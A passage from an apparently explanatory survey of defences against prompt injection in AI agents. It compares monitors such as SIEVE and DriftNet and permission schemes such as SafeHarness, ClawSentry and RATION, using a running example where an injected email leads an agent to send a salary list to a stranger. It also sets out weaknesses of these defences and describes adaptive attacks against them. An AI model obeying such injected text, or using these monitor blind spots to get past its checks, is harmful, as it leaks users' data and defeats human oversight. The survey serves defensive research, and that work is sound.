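Like DRIFT, these monitors can act before a call runs. They need the user's request and a capable judge, but no plan. They typically raise false alarms on useful steps whose connection to the request isn't obvious, particularly if the reason for the step is in a tool result that the judge can't see.

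### SIEVE uses the judge only when rules can't decide

Consulting a judge on every call is slow and expensive, and ordinary code can settle some of the cases. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, therefore combine a plan with a judge. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the request into a graph of expected calls, with one of three rules for each argument:

- The argument must equal a value in the request, such as an amount of $50.
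- It must equal a particular field of an earlier result.
- It must come from an earlier result, but the exact value isn't yet known.

When the agent proposes a call, code checks whether the call fits exactly one expected step and whether every argument has the right value. If so, the call runs. All other monitored calls go to a second stage, including those that code can't resolve, such as the honest email to Dana. No fixed rule can confirm that the body of that email is a fair summary of the inbox.

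The second stage combines four scores between 0 and 1:

S = 0.7 × need + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

*Need* is a judge model's estimate of how necessary the call is for the task. *Relevance* measures how similar the agent's stated reason is to the request. *Source* is a trust score for the data behind the call, and *risk* is a preset value for the tool, such as 0.1 for reading a file and 1 for transferring money. SIEVE runs the call if S is at least 0.8, blocks it if S is 0.5 or less, and asks the user if S is between those values.

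The judge's estimate of need largely determines the result. If need is 0, S can't exceed 0.3, so SIEVE always blocks the call. If need is 1, S is at least 0.7, so SIEVE never blocks the call outright. Hostile text that pushes the judge's estimate to 1 can therefore cause a harmful call to run, or at least to reach the user as a question.

Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a newer test set in which the agent has to work out the right action from what it reads. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, attack success fell from 33.1% to 5.94% over 320 attacks, while utility without an attack fell only from 100% to 97.5%. DRIFT had a similar attack success rate in the same test, 6.6%, but completed only 82.5% of the harmless tasks. SIEVE did less well with GPT-5.4 mini, where attack success fell from 22.5% to 2.5% but utility under attack also fell, from 31.9% to 20.6%.

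When the developers sent every monitored call to the judge, an average task needed 3.60 judgements. The rules reduced this to 2.05, so more than half of the calls still needed the judge. The share of harmless tasks completed stayed the same.

### The adaptive test allowed one rewrite

Liang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks on SIEVE. They gave another model, Kimi K2.6, the user's task, the original injected text and its goal, SIEVE's scoring policy and threshold, and the record of how SIEVE had judged the original attack. Kimi K2.6 then rewrote the injected text once. The number of successful attacks rose from 19 to 24 out of 320 (5.94% to 7.5%).

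The attacker had plenty of information but could change only the wording of the injected text. The text's location, the action it called for and that action's key arguments were fixed. A real attacker could choose a goal closer to the user's task, hide the text somewhere else, or keep trying after a failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied with attacks that could adapt far more freely. The small increase in SIEVE's test is therefore weak evidence of how SIEVE would perform against a persistent attacker.

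The 19 original successes point to a weakness that attackers can exploit without better wording. In each, the user had told the agent to follow a task described in an outside source, such as an email or document, where the attacker had replaced the real task. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event. The attacker had changed the item to sharing a budget file with an outsider, and SIEVE's judge approved the call because it matched the event. No genuine version of the event was available for comparison, so even the user might not have recognised the substitution.

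### DriftNet learns from complete runs

A monitor can instead learn from examples to recognize a hijacked run. DriftNet, a detector by Pinjari and Saint-Germain that reads logs, works this way. Unlike counterfactual tests, it doesn't run the agent again, but it reads the log after the run, so it can't block a call.

For each step, DriftNet takes the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result, and a ready-made text model turns them into a list of numbers. DriftNet adds four numbers about email and web addresses in the arguments, including whether any lie outside the user's known world, such as their organisation and contacts. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then considers all the steps together. It has two outputs. One is the probability that an injection took over the run. The other is a label for every step:

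- *benign*: the step serves the user's task
- *injection point*: the step's result contains an instruction that the agent later follows
- *hijacked*: the step serves the attacker
- *failed injection*: the result contains an instruction that the agent resists

In the email example, a monitor working correctly would label reading the inbox as the injection point, opening the salary list and sending the outside email as hijacked, and sending the summary to Dana as benign. An operator could then see which message to distrust and which actions to investigate. If the agent had ignored the stranger, reading the inbox would count as a failed injection and the run shouldn't raise an alarm.

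Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained DriftNet on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial runs with 71,024 labelled steps. The runs cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. Successful attacks occur in 5,536 runs, 4,000 are ordinary, 1,500 contain attacks that the agent resisted, and 1,500 are harmless runs that resemble attacks, such as one with a genuine security warning. The test runs used task templates that did not appear in training.

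For comparison, Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple classifier on six features, including counts of steps, calls to risky tools and suspicious keywords. The table shows the percentage of test runs that each method flagged. A good detector has high numbers in the first three rows and low numbers in the rest.

| Type of run | Number of runs | Simple classifier | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent serves the attacker from then on | 450 | 90.2 | 99.8 |
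| Agent obeys for one or two steps, then recovers | 208 | 11.1 | 98.6 |
| Agent obeys several steps later | 117 | 17.1 | 93.2 |
| Agent resists the attack | 218 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless run that resembles an attack | 204 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary run | 525 | 9.0 | 1.5 |

DriftNet's overall F1 score was 0.983. It identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked runs. The steps it labelled as hijacked had an average overlap of 0.979 with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The simple classifier did worst when one or two bad calls were surrounded by normal work, as they are in the email example.

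These scores probably overstate how well DriftNet would work in practice. One language model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated all the runs, and none has more than 11 steps. The names in the data also partly reveal which runs were attacked. A lookup that uses only a run's fictional user and company can tell attacked runs from the others with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the more common answer. DriftNet reads text that contains those names, so some of its success at flagging whole runs may come from them, though the names can't explain how it finds the right step within a run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain haven't tested it on real agents or against attackers who know about it.

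### Unusual calls are not always hostile

Simpler behaviour monitors learn only from normal activity. A frequency baseline records how often an agent uses each tool, while an order baseline records which tool usually follows which. An order baseline can score a run by adding up how surprising each step is:

score = −Σ log P(this tool | previous tool)

Suppose an agent has read the inbox 1,000 times and called the file tool next only twice. The probability of that step is 0.002, so it adds −ln 0.002, or about 6.2, to the score, and the theft of the salary list would stand out. But the step adds the same amount the first time the user asks the agent to check an email against a contract on file, because the score measures only how rare a step is. An agent with 20 tools has 20³ = 8,000 possible sequences of three calls, so even a long history may lack many that users will eventually need.

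Such a baseline can also miss an attack. If an accounts assistant normally reads an email, opens a file and sends a message, an attacker can steal data through the same steps in the same order. The recipient differs, but a record of tool names doesn't include the recipient.

DriftNet is less likely to mistake a new task for an attack, because it learns from attacks and harmless lookalikes as well as normal work, and it reads the arguments. Its false alarms come mostly from coding and web browsing. Routine clean-up commands can resemble an intruder's actions after a break-in, and a browsing agent often has good reason to visit addresses not already associated with the user. A higher alarm threshold wouldn't help much, because DriftNet gave 12 of its 14 false alarms a probability above 0.99.

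When attacks are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. If one run in 1,000 were hijacked and the rest were ordinary, only about 6% of DriftNet's alarms would be real, based on its test rates.

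## How are permissions tightened during a task?

How far software should tighten an agent's permissions depends on how reliable the trigger is. A false alarm does little harm if it only adds a line to a log, but it can ruin the user's task if the software responds by taking tools away from the agent.

Defences use two kinds of trigger to tighten permissions. A *taint trigger* fires as soon as untrusted data enters the agent's context, whatever the data contains. An *alarm trigger* fires when a monitor reports a likely attack. In the email example, the taint trigger fires when the inbox tool returns the unread messages. The alarm trigger might fire at the same moment, if a text classifier detects the stranger's instruction, or only when the agent tries to send the salary list, or not at all. The taint trigger can't miss the stranger's email if the labels are right, but harmless emails also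 set it off.

### What software can take away

Either trigger can lead to several kinds of restriction, and each leaves something open.

| What software restricts | Example in the email task | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of tools | Turn off every tool that sends | The agent can still open the salary list |
| Arguments | Let the file tool open only files that the user named | The agent can still send what it has already read |
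| Destinations | Let email go only to Dana | Salary figures can still reach Dana in the summary |
| Network access | Block all outside connections | The agent can still change or delete local files |
| Credentials | Swap the agent's login for one that can't open the payroll folder | The agent still has any payroll data it read earlier |
| Call budgets | Allow one more email in this task | One email is enough to send the list |
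| Automatic action | Ask the user to approve each email | A hurried user may approve the wrong one |

Restricting where the agent can send data stops the theft without blocking the summary. Limiting the agent's credentials also applies to routes that the monitoring software doesn't cover, provided every program the agent starts has to use the same limited login.

Budgets matter when each action is acceptable but the total is not. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart the service, so a rule that checks one call at a time would allow every restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

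### Capability attenuation after an untrusted read

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, propose a defence against hostile text that spreads between agents through stored files and messages. One part of it, *capability attenuation*, is a taint trigger in its plainest form. It has two rules:

R↑(s) ∧ Untrusted(s) ⇒ Contaminated(L)

Contaminated(L) ∧ Aᴴ ⇒ deny ∨ guard

The first rule covers an *exposed read*, R↑(s), in which the contents of a source s reach the model. If the source is untrusted, software marks the model's current state, L, as contaminated. Under the second rule, the software then refuses any high-risk action, Aᴴ, or holds it for approval. Like a context label, the mark does not indicate whether the text influenced the model, which Zha and Wang consider impossible to decide in general.

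A high-risk action here is one that can store, amplify, execute or spread the influence of untrusted text. Examples include sending messages, running shell commands, changing permissions and writing to trusted memory. A contaminated agent can still summarise, classify and extract information. It can also write ordinary output files, but software labels these files as tainted.

In the email task, the agent becomes contaminated when it reads the inbox. It can still write the summary, and it can open the salary list if the operator treats reading a file as low-risk. But sending either email is a high-risk action, so the software either blocks it or asks the user first. If it asks, the user has to confirm that Dana should get the summary, even though they already requested this.

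The choice between refusing a high-risk action and asking a person to approve it affects what the defence guarantees. Zha and Wang prove that hostile text can't be stored, read back and then used to drive a high-risk action. For text that arrives from outside, their proof assumes that software refuses the action, so if a person can approve it instead, the guarantee depends on that person's judgement. The proof also assumes that software checks every high-risk action and every exposed read, and that labels persist between sessions.

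If a tainted file is already in storage, the defence instead blocks the agent from reading it while the agent still has high-risk permissions. An ordinary program can still check the file and return a short result, such as an error code, because the model never sees the file's text.

Zha and Wang tested the defence on one agent framework and report that it blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work. They report neither a task completion rate nor the number of approval requests, so it isn't clear how much work could continue. An assistant that reads outside mail and then sends mail would trigger the rule on almost every task. When Costa and colleagues applied comparable policies to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, the share of tasks it completed fell by about half.

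### SafeHarness lowers the ceiling one step at a time

Alarms are rarer than untrusted reads, so a system that waits for them can leave an agent's tools alone in most tasks. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, built such a system into the software that runs the agent. It sorts tools into five tiers, from reading to destructive actions such as deleting a database. A *degradation level* from 0 to 4 sets the highest tier that the agent may use:

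| Degradation level | Highest tier allowed | Tier that this level turns off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Destructive | None |
| 1 | Network | Destructive |
| 2 | Execute | Network |
| 3 | Write | Execute |
| 4 | Read-only | Write |

The agent also needs a *capability token* for each tool. SafeHarness issues the tokens at the start of a session, and by default each one expires after 600 seconds or 50 calls. A cryptographic signature protects it against tampering. Before a tool runs, SafeHarness checks the token, the tool's tier and any file paths, and it confirms that nobody has altered the tool's description since the operator registered it. A call that passes these checks then goes through up to three stages of verification:

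1. Ordinary code gives the call a risk score from 0 to 1, based on the tool, its arguments and the files involved. A score below 0.3 lets the call run, and a score of 0.7 or more blocks it.
2. If the score is in between, a judge model classifies the call as safe, uncertain or unsafe. An unsafe verdict blocks the call and raises the degradation level by one.
3. If the judge is uncertain, it considers whether the user's intent or an injection is the likelier cause of the call. If it answers that an injection caused the call, SafeHarness blocks the call, restores the environment from its latest checkpoint and raises the degradation level by one.

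In the published algorithm, only the judge's verdicts raise the level. When the rules alone score a call at 0.7 or higher, SafeHarness blocks the call but doesn't change the ceiling. The most blatant calls therefore may not change what the agent is allowed to do next.

SafeHarness also calculates a *violation rate* over the last 20 actions:

violation rate = actions with a violation / actions in the window

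A violation can be a blocked tool call, a detected injection or an unsafe verdict. When the violation rate exceeds 0.3, every later call goes to the judge, even if the rules would have allowed it. With a full window of 20, this takes seven violations, because six give a rate of exactly 0.3.

The formula is more sensitive at the start of a task. If the window holds only three actions, one violation gives a rate of 1/3, which is enough to reach the threshold. An attack that begins after 20 clean actions needs seven violations to reach it. The salary theft takes two tool calls, and the hostile message could count as a third violation if the text filter detected it. Three violations in a full window give a rate of 0.15, so the theft could be over before the rate reached the threshold. A separate rule partly makes up for this by sending the next call to the judge whenever the filter has marked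 a text as untrusted.

The effect of a high violation rate isn't entirely clear. In the main description, it makes SafeHarness check calls more thoroughly but doesn't lower the ceiling. In one of the appendix's example runs, however, the degradation level rises from 1 to 2 when the rate reaches 0.33, after the rules have blocked three calls. The threshold in that run also appears to include 0.3 itself, in which case six violations in a full window would be enough.

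### The salary list and the first confirmed attack

Suppose SafeHarness's text filter misses the stranger's instruction. Opening the salary list only requires reading a file, so SafeHarness probably gives the action a low risk score and allows it. The agent then proposes the email to the outside address. The judge is uncertain at first, but then attributes the call to an injection. SafeHarness blocks the email, restores the checkpoint and moves from level 0 to level 1.

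Level 1 turns off destructive tools. The email assistant has none, so it can still do everything it could before. Its email tool presumably belongs to the network tier, which stays available. If the agent tries to send the list again, the outcome still depends on the rules and the judge.

A second alarm would raise the level to 2 and turn off the email tool, but then Dana couldn't get her summary either. No level lets the agent email Dana but not the stranger, because the tiers group tools by type, regardless of recipient. Even at level 4, the agent could open the salary list.

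The order of the tiers suits an operator who is mainly worried about deletion. SafeHarness leaves the network open after the first alarm, so the agent could still send stolen data out of the system. Level 2 turns off network tools, but data might still get out because the agent can run programs, which can open their own network connections unless the environment blocks them.

### Rollback may leave the hostile text in the context

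SafeHarness takes a checkpoint every three steps, saving the file system, the agent's protected memory and the length of its execution history. Restoring a checkpoint can undo a file change but can't recall a sent email.

Rollback also doesn't seem to remove the hostile text from the context. In Lin and colleagues' algorithm, rollback applies to the environment. The loop then skips the blocked call and continues with the same messages, including the stranger's email and the salary list. The checkpoint records how long the history was, so software could in principle cut the conversation back to that point, but Lin and colleagues don't describe such a step. Even if the conversation were cut back, the stranger's email would still be in the inbox, and the agent would find it again when it resumed the summary.

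A checkpoint can also come too late. In the email task, the agent reads the inbox in its first tool call, opens the salary list in its second, and sends the list in its third. If SafeHarness saves its checkpoint just before the third call, the hostile text has already reached the model. If the agent had saved a note based on that text by then, the checkpoint would contain the note too.

Unlike SafeHarness, AgentSentry and CausalArmor clean the hostile text before the agent tries again. SafeHarness would probably benefit from similar cleaning, because its agent makes its next decision with the same hostile text in context and, after a first alarm, still has most of its tools.

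### What the SafeHarness tests measured

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 tasks designed to reveal unsafe behaviour. They ran each task without an attack and with five types of attack, including indirect injection. The table shows results, as percentages, for DeepSeek-Chat in two set-ups. In ReAct, one agent alternates between reasoning and acting for up to five steps. In the multi-agent set-up, a second model criticises each proposed action.

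| Set-up | Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed | Completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 49.2 | 95.3 | 45.6 |
| ReAct | Safety prompt only | 38.7 | 94.7 | 55.7 |
| ReAct | SafeHarness | 26.4 | 94.3 | 67.5 |
| Multi-agent | None | 39.4 | 86.5 | 48.1 |
| Multi-agent | Safety prompt only | 29.2 | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| Multi-agent | SafeHarness | 20.2 | 77.9 | 59.4 |

In the ReAct set-up, a safety policy in the prompt achieved a reduction of 10.5 percentage points, nearly half of SafeHarness's 22.8. In the multi-agent set-up, fewer attacks succeeded with SafeHarness than with the prompt policy, but the agents also completed fewer tasks safely.

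Lin and colleagues attribute the fall in multi-agent task completion, from 86.5% to 77.9%, to SafeHarness blocking unsafe work. Their results without an attack are consistent with this. Completion fell from 81.5% to 69.5%, but the share of tasks completed safely, calculated from the reported rates, rose slightly, from 45.0% to 47.5%. However, that share was 63.5% with the safety prompt alone. SafeHarness mostly turned unsafe results into failures, while the prompt got the agents to complete many more tasks safely.

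These figures only partly measure the effect of prompt injection, because the correct response in nearly two-thirds of the full benchmark's tasks is to refuse the user's own request. An agent can therefore act unsafely with no attacker involved. The undefended ReAct agent behaved unsafely in 47.7% of the tasks it completed without an attack and 44.6% of those it completed under indirect injection. The reported attack success rate for indirect injection, 43.5%, is that 44.6% multiplied by the 97.5% of tasks the agent completed, so it appears to count every unsafe result, whether or not the attacker caused it. SafeHarness lowered this rate to 25.5%, and the safety prompt lowered it to 33.5%.

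The tests also can't show whether tightening permissions helped. The appendix breaks the results down by attack type and describes example runs, but it includes no experiment that turns off only the degradation levels. ReAct runs were also too short to use many of the mechanisms. A five-step run can't use up a 50-call token or fill a 20-action window. The filter, the rules and the judge probably account for most of the improvement.

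The tools were simulated, so the tests don't show how well rollback would work with a real mail server or database. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge inside SafeHarness and the judge that scored the results. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that if it tends to miss some kind of unsafe call, SafeHarness could let that call through and the scoring could then count the result as safe.

### ClawSentry remembers what it refused

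A narrower response to an alarm is to remember the specific action that caused it. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei et al., 2026) describes a gateway that checks the tool calls of coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. The gateway mainly protects against malicious *skills*, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts that users install from third parties.

Before a session starts, an operator can record what the task needs, such as access to a particular deployment folder. These session rules can only make a decision stricter, by changing it to "block" or "hold for review", so they can't overturn a refusal by another part of the gateway. New permissions can come only through the operator's own channels, so a sentence in an email that claims to grant permission has no effect.

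ClawSentry also stores every effect it has denied during the session. It describes each call by its effect and target, so the same action gets a similar description whether the agent attempts it through a shell command, a script or a built-in tool. It compares each new call with the stored list before the usual checks. Fixed rules handle exact repeats and clearly equivalent destructive actions. If a call only resembles an earlier refusal, a model with read-only tools investigates it.

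In the email example, suppose ClawSentry refuses to send the salary list to the outside address. If the agent then tries to upload the list to the stranger through a browser, the new call should match the stored refusal, while the summary for Dana should not. Matching calls against past refusals is much closer to what the user wants than turning off a whole tier of tools, but it doesn't help with the first attempt because the memory is empty until ClawSentry has refused something.

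Earlier alarms also raise the risk score of later calls. With ClawSentry's high-security settings, the score is

B = 0.40 × max(tool, target, command) + 0.25 × history + 0.15 × distrust

S = B × (1 + 0.70 × injection / 3)

Here *history* reflects recent high-risk decisions and unusually frequent calls, *distrust* reflects how little the operator trusts the agent and its workspace, and *injection* measures signs of manipulation in the text. If the most dangerous part of a call scores 2 and everything else scores 0, then S = 0.8, which is medium risk. If recent alarms then raise the history score to 2, S becomes 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, above the high-risk threshold of 1.2. The score mainly helps determine how closely ClawSentry reviews the call, and fixed rules can block a call whatever its score.

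Wang and colleagues tested the ClawSentry gateway with five combinations of agent software and model. On SkillsSafety, a set of 155 cases with malicious skills, the attack success rate was between 33.5% and 49.7% without the gateway and between 9.1% and 15.0% with it. For attacks hidden inside legitimate tasks in another set, SkillInject, the rate fell from 39.6% to 2.6% for Codex with GPT-5.4, while task success stayed at about 83%.

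On SkillsSafety, task success fell by 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points with ClawSentry. These runs had no user, so ClawSentry blocked every call it would otherwise have held for review. The figures without ClawSentry also come from the benchmark's publication, not from new runs. When Wang and colleagues ran both conditions on 60 cases, task success fell by 6.7 points, from 31.7% to 25.0%. On tasks with harmless skills, the agents still succeeded 98.7% of the time.

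Much of ClawSentry's protection comes from reviewing each skill before the agent first uses it, which isn't tightening during a task. In a test on up to 60 cases, removing that review raised attack success from 12.7% (7 of 55 usable cases) to 23.7%. Removing the memory of denied effects raised it to 19.3% (11 of 57), but that increase could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues didn't test the session rules separately, and none of the attacks was designed with ClawSentry's rules in mind.

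### RATION combines fixed limits with budgets

SafeHarness and ClawSentry both become stricter after an alarm. DRIFT also changes its rules during a task, but mostly to allow calls that its plan left out. RATION starts with narrow permissions and uses alarms only to make the agent pause.

Before the task begins, a language model reads the user's request and extracts *explicit constraints*. A constraint can fix a value (Dana's address is the only allowed recipient), limit a single action (a transfer of at most $200), or limit a total (at most three emails in the whole task). The model also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. RATION uses past runs in that category to list the permitted tools and to set thresholds for total tool calls, calls that write or execute something, and tokens. Each threshold is normally the 95th percentile of those past runs.

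During the task, ordinary code checks each call. RATION blocks any call that breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, RATION holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. If the agent then proposes the same call again, the call usually goes through.

Suppose the threshold for write and execute calls is four. RATION holds the fifth call and raises the threshold to six, holds the seventh and raises it to nine, and then holds the tenth. An agent that continues after each pause can therefore make ten such calls with only three pauses. Each pause raises the threshold and lets the model decide whether to continue, even though the hostile text may be steering it.

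Each threshold is set so that about 5% of runs like the past ones would exceed it. With three thresholds, between about 5% and 15% of harmless runs would pause at least once, depending on how much the three measures overlap. RATION can use a trigger that fires this often because a pause disrupts a task less than losing a tool does.

In the email example, the constraint on recipients blocks the email to the outside address. The tool list could stop the attack a step earlier if past summary tasks never opened files. The thresholds would probably do nothing, since the theft adds only two calls, but they are more useful when an injected task takes many steps. In an example from Du and colleagues, a hostile quote request is meant to make the agent send an unauthorised email and add a new contact. RATION blocks the email, and further calls caused by the attack then exceed a threshold. When the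 agent reconsiders, it drops the injected task and finishes the user's task.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 on the newest, DTap, and GPT-4.1 on the others. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: RATION | Utility without attack: no defence | Utility without attack: RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7 | 16.5 | 80.7 | 80.4 |
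| AgentDyn | 53.7 | 1.4 | 68.3 | 63.3 |
| AgentDojo | 62.5 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| ASB | 46.8 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 80.0 |

Adding the controls one at a time shows how much the budgets contribute. On AgentDyn, explicit constraints alone cut attack success from 53.7% to 9.1%, and adding the tool list reduced it to 5.9%. The behavioural thresholds lowered it to 1.4%, but utility without an attack fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. On the telecom part of DTap, the constraints and tool list cut attack success from 42.3% to 6.4%, and the thresholds didn't change it. Most of the protection therefore comes from limits that apply from the start of the task.

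The past runs in these tests came from the same benchmarks, although RATION never used a request's own runs to set its limits. A new deployment may not have past runs that match its requests so closely. On the telecom tasks, Du and colleagues also tested attacks they had optimised against RATION, and up to 15.7% succeeded. Most of the successes relied on altered tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When they added a check that restored the original descriptions, at most 1.2% of the attacks succeeded.

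### Graded or immediate tightening

Waiting for a second alarm before turning off a tool can nearly double an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attempts to email the salary list, and the agent tries again after each refusal. If the first catch turns off the email tool, the theft succeeds only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 10% chance. If the tool stays on until the second catch, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the tool is never turned off, the attacker has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of succeeding within five attempts.

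False alarms pull the other way. At a rate of 1% per call, a harmless task of 20 calls has, as before, about an 18% chance of at least one, but only about a 1.7% chance of two or more. Immediate tightening would therefore take the email tool away in roughly ten times as many harmless tasks. (Both calculations treat the monitor's errors as independent and ignore SafeHarness's recovery rule, which lowers the degradation level after five safe actions.)

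Immediate tightening also gives outsiders a way to disrupt the agent. If one suspicious message turns off the email tool, anyone who can message the user can stop the summary from reaching Dana. With a taint trigger, the message doesn't have to look suspicious.

Which risk matters more depends on whether the user can undo the action. If an agent wrongly edits a file, a checkpoint can restore it, so waiting for a second alarm is reasonable. But the user can't take back an email containing the salary list, and a system that needs two alarms before it blocks the email tool may get the second one after the email has been sent.

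For actions that nobody can undo, tightening permissions immediately is much less disruptive if the restriction is narrow. For example, software could limit email to Dana's address after one alarm, or as soon as the agent reads the inbox. A false alarm would do no harm in this task, because Dana would still get her summary. This works less well when the right recipient appears only in the untrusted text, which is the problem ROPE had with the electricity bill.

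## When are permissions restored, and who decides?

Limiting email to Dana's address works because the user named her at the start. Other tasks need things that nobody could name in advance, and an agent whose permissions can only shrink will fail at those tasks.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes several such tasks. In one, the user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them. The agent calls the service at the address in its plan and gets an error because the operator has replaced that address. To finish the task, the agent needs to look up the current documentation, switch to the new address and adapt the code that reads the reply, which it can't do if it has to stick to its first plan.

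In another, the user asks the agent to pay a bill emailed by a particular sender. The payee's details are in the email or the attached invoice. CaMeL's rule for payments accepts a recipient only if the user supplied it, so it blocks the payment. The same rule is too lenient when the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet he bought at a certain shop. The agent may look up the price online, where a hostile page can inflate it, and the rule would allow the payment because it checks the recipient but not the amount. An update may therefore have to loosen the rule for one argument and tighten it for another.

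A plan could include branches for expected failures, such as looking up the documentation if a call fails. But a developer who asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing can't list in advance every log file the agent will need. An attacker who can cause an error can also choose which branch the agent takes.

### Hostile text can also ask for permissions

Xiang and colleagues conclude that both the plan and the policy have to change during many tasks. They call this a "security paradox" because the information that justifies a change often comes from an untrusted source. For example, the stranger's email could claim that Dana has a new address. If the agent believes the claim, its request to write to that address looks much like the request to use the new billing address.

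One proposal restricts what the decision-maker reads. The agent submits a structured change, such as "replace address A with address B", along with a record of its steps so far. A judge model accepts or rejects the change without reading the page or email that prompted it. By contrast, Progent, an earlier defence, uses a model that reads raw tool results before it adjusts the policy.

The attacker then can't argue with the judge, but can still supply address B. If B is on the billing company's own domain, the judge has some reason to accept it. If Dana's supposed new address is at an unfamiliar domain, the judge should refuse or ask the user. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* is a position paper with no experiments, so it gives no figures for how often such a judge would be right. AgentDojo would be a poor test, because only six of its 97 tasks require a new plan or policy.

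### Starting again without the stranger's text

Suppose software has turned off the email tool because the assistant read the inbox, and Dana is still waiting for her summary. Restoring the tool should let the assistant send Dana the summary without letting it send the salary list to the stranger.

The software can restore access to the email tool by opening a **fresh context** that contains the user's request but not the stranger's message, which caused the restriction. But the summary came from the inbox, so the software has to bring it into the new context without letting the model read it, as FIDES does with variables.

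*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design by Kravchenko and colleagues, in which the agent processes untrusted data in a disposable branch. Software checks the structured result before the main agent receives it, then discards the branch's transcript. A list of dates is easier to check than a free-text summary, which can have the right format and still contain an instruction.

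A fresh context has to leave out the old conversation completely. If a model summarizes that conversation for the new context, the summary may keep the injected instruction and omit a refusal by the user.

The agent could also find the stranger's message in the inbox again, as it could after a rollback. Xiang and colleagues write that in many settings an agent probably shouldn't keep using a source in which it has found an injection. That makes sense for a web page, since whoever planted the instruction may also have changed the page's figures. An inbox is different because each message has its own sender, so one hostile message is weak evidence about the others.

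### Relabelling by fixed code

Software can also restore a permission by changing the label on a piece of data. **Endorsement** marks untrusted data as trustworthy enough for a particular use. **Declassification** marks secret data as safe to release.

Ordinary code can endorse data if it has something reliable to compare the data with. For example, it could allow payment of an electricity bill if the account number on the bill matches the one in the user's payment records from before the bill arrived. A bill from a new supplier would have no earlier record, so the user would have to decide.

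In the email task, code can endorse the call and its recipient, Dana, but not the summary, because a fixed rule can't be used to check whether a summary is fair. The email body therefore keeps its untrusted label.

Xiang and colleagues suggest having a model write a small checking program for each step. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program could accept only a number from the revenue cell under the right heading. This would stop an instruction hidden in a paragraph elsewhere on the page, but it would not catch a false number in the revenue cell.

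*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the declassification policies that Costa and colleagues wrote for FIDES. Private data may leave if the agent decided to send it while its context was trusted, or if every recipient already has the right to read it. Under the first condition, the summary can go to Dana even though she isn't on the inbox's reader list. Once the model has read the stranger's message, only the second condition can apply, and Dana doesn't meet it, so the summary couldn't go to her.

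### SafeHarness restores a level after five safe actions

SafeHarness restores permissions automatically. After five consecutive actions without a violation, it lowers the degradation level by one, which gives the agent back one class of tools. It also returns its checks to their normal strictness. Lin and colleagues added this rule so that a single alarm wouldn't limit an agent permanently. Operators can change the number of violation-free actions required.

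The rule works well after a false alarm but is riskier after a real one. Suppose two alarms have raised the level to 2 and turned off the email tool. The agent then reads five more messages. Reading is low-risk, so the rules approve each call, and SafeHarness returns to level 1. The agent regains its email tool while the stranger's instruction is presumably still in the context.

If the agent had kept trying to send the salary list, the blocked calls would have interrupted the run of safe actions. The rule can therefore keep the restriction in place during a repeated attack, but it is much less effective when the next harmful step comes later in the task.

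A calculation with invented numbers shows how little five safe actions prove. Suppose that after the alarm there is a 50% chance that the hostile text is still steering the agent. A hijacked agent takes a safe-looking action 90% of the time, and an unaffected agent does so 99% of the time. After five safe actions, the chance that the agent is still hijacked is

0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.99⁵) ≈ 0.38

So the risk has fallen only from 50% to 38%. The true risk may be higher, because the agent took those five actions without a working email tool, so they are weak evidence of what it would do with one.

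Lin and colleagues' five-step ReAct runs can't show whether recovery is safe, because none could include an alarm followed by five safe actions.

### Permissions that end with the task

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, avoid restoring permissions within a task by giving each task its own. Their system is called AgentSentry, but it is unrelated to the causal defence of the same name. It works as follows:

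1. A component translates the user's command into a structured description of the task.
2. Another component uses predefined templates to turn this description into a small set of permissions.
3. Software intercepts every action and blocks it unless a rule allows that agent to perform that operation on that resource for that task.
4. When the task ends, the permissions expire.

New permissions come only from a new command by the user.

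The demonstration ran on an Android emulator. A user asked an agent to register for an app, which required a code from a verification email. An attacker had added an instruction to the email telling the agent to forward the user's private messages. The agent forwarded them when it had broad permissions. When AgentSentry limited it to briefly reading email from the app's domain, with no permission to send any, the software blocked the forwarding and the agent still read the code and completed the registration.

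The demonstration shows that the parts can work together on one task, but not how often the templates would block legitimate actions or how the system would perform on a benchmark or against an adaptive attack. The task was also easy to protect because it never required the agent to send email. For the summary, the template would have to allow email only to Dana. The system's rules can be that specific, but someone has to write a suitable template first, and a template is unlikely to anticipate a billing service that moves during the task.

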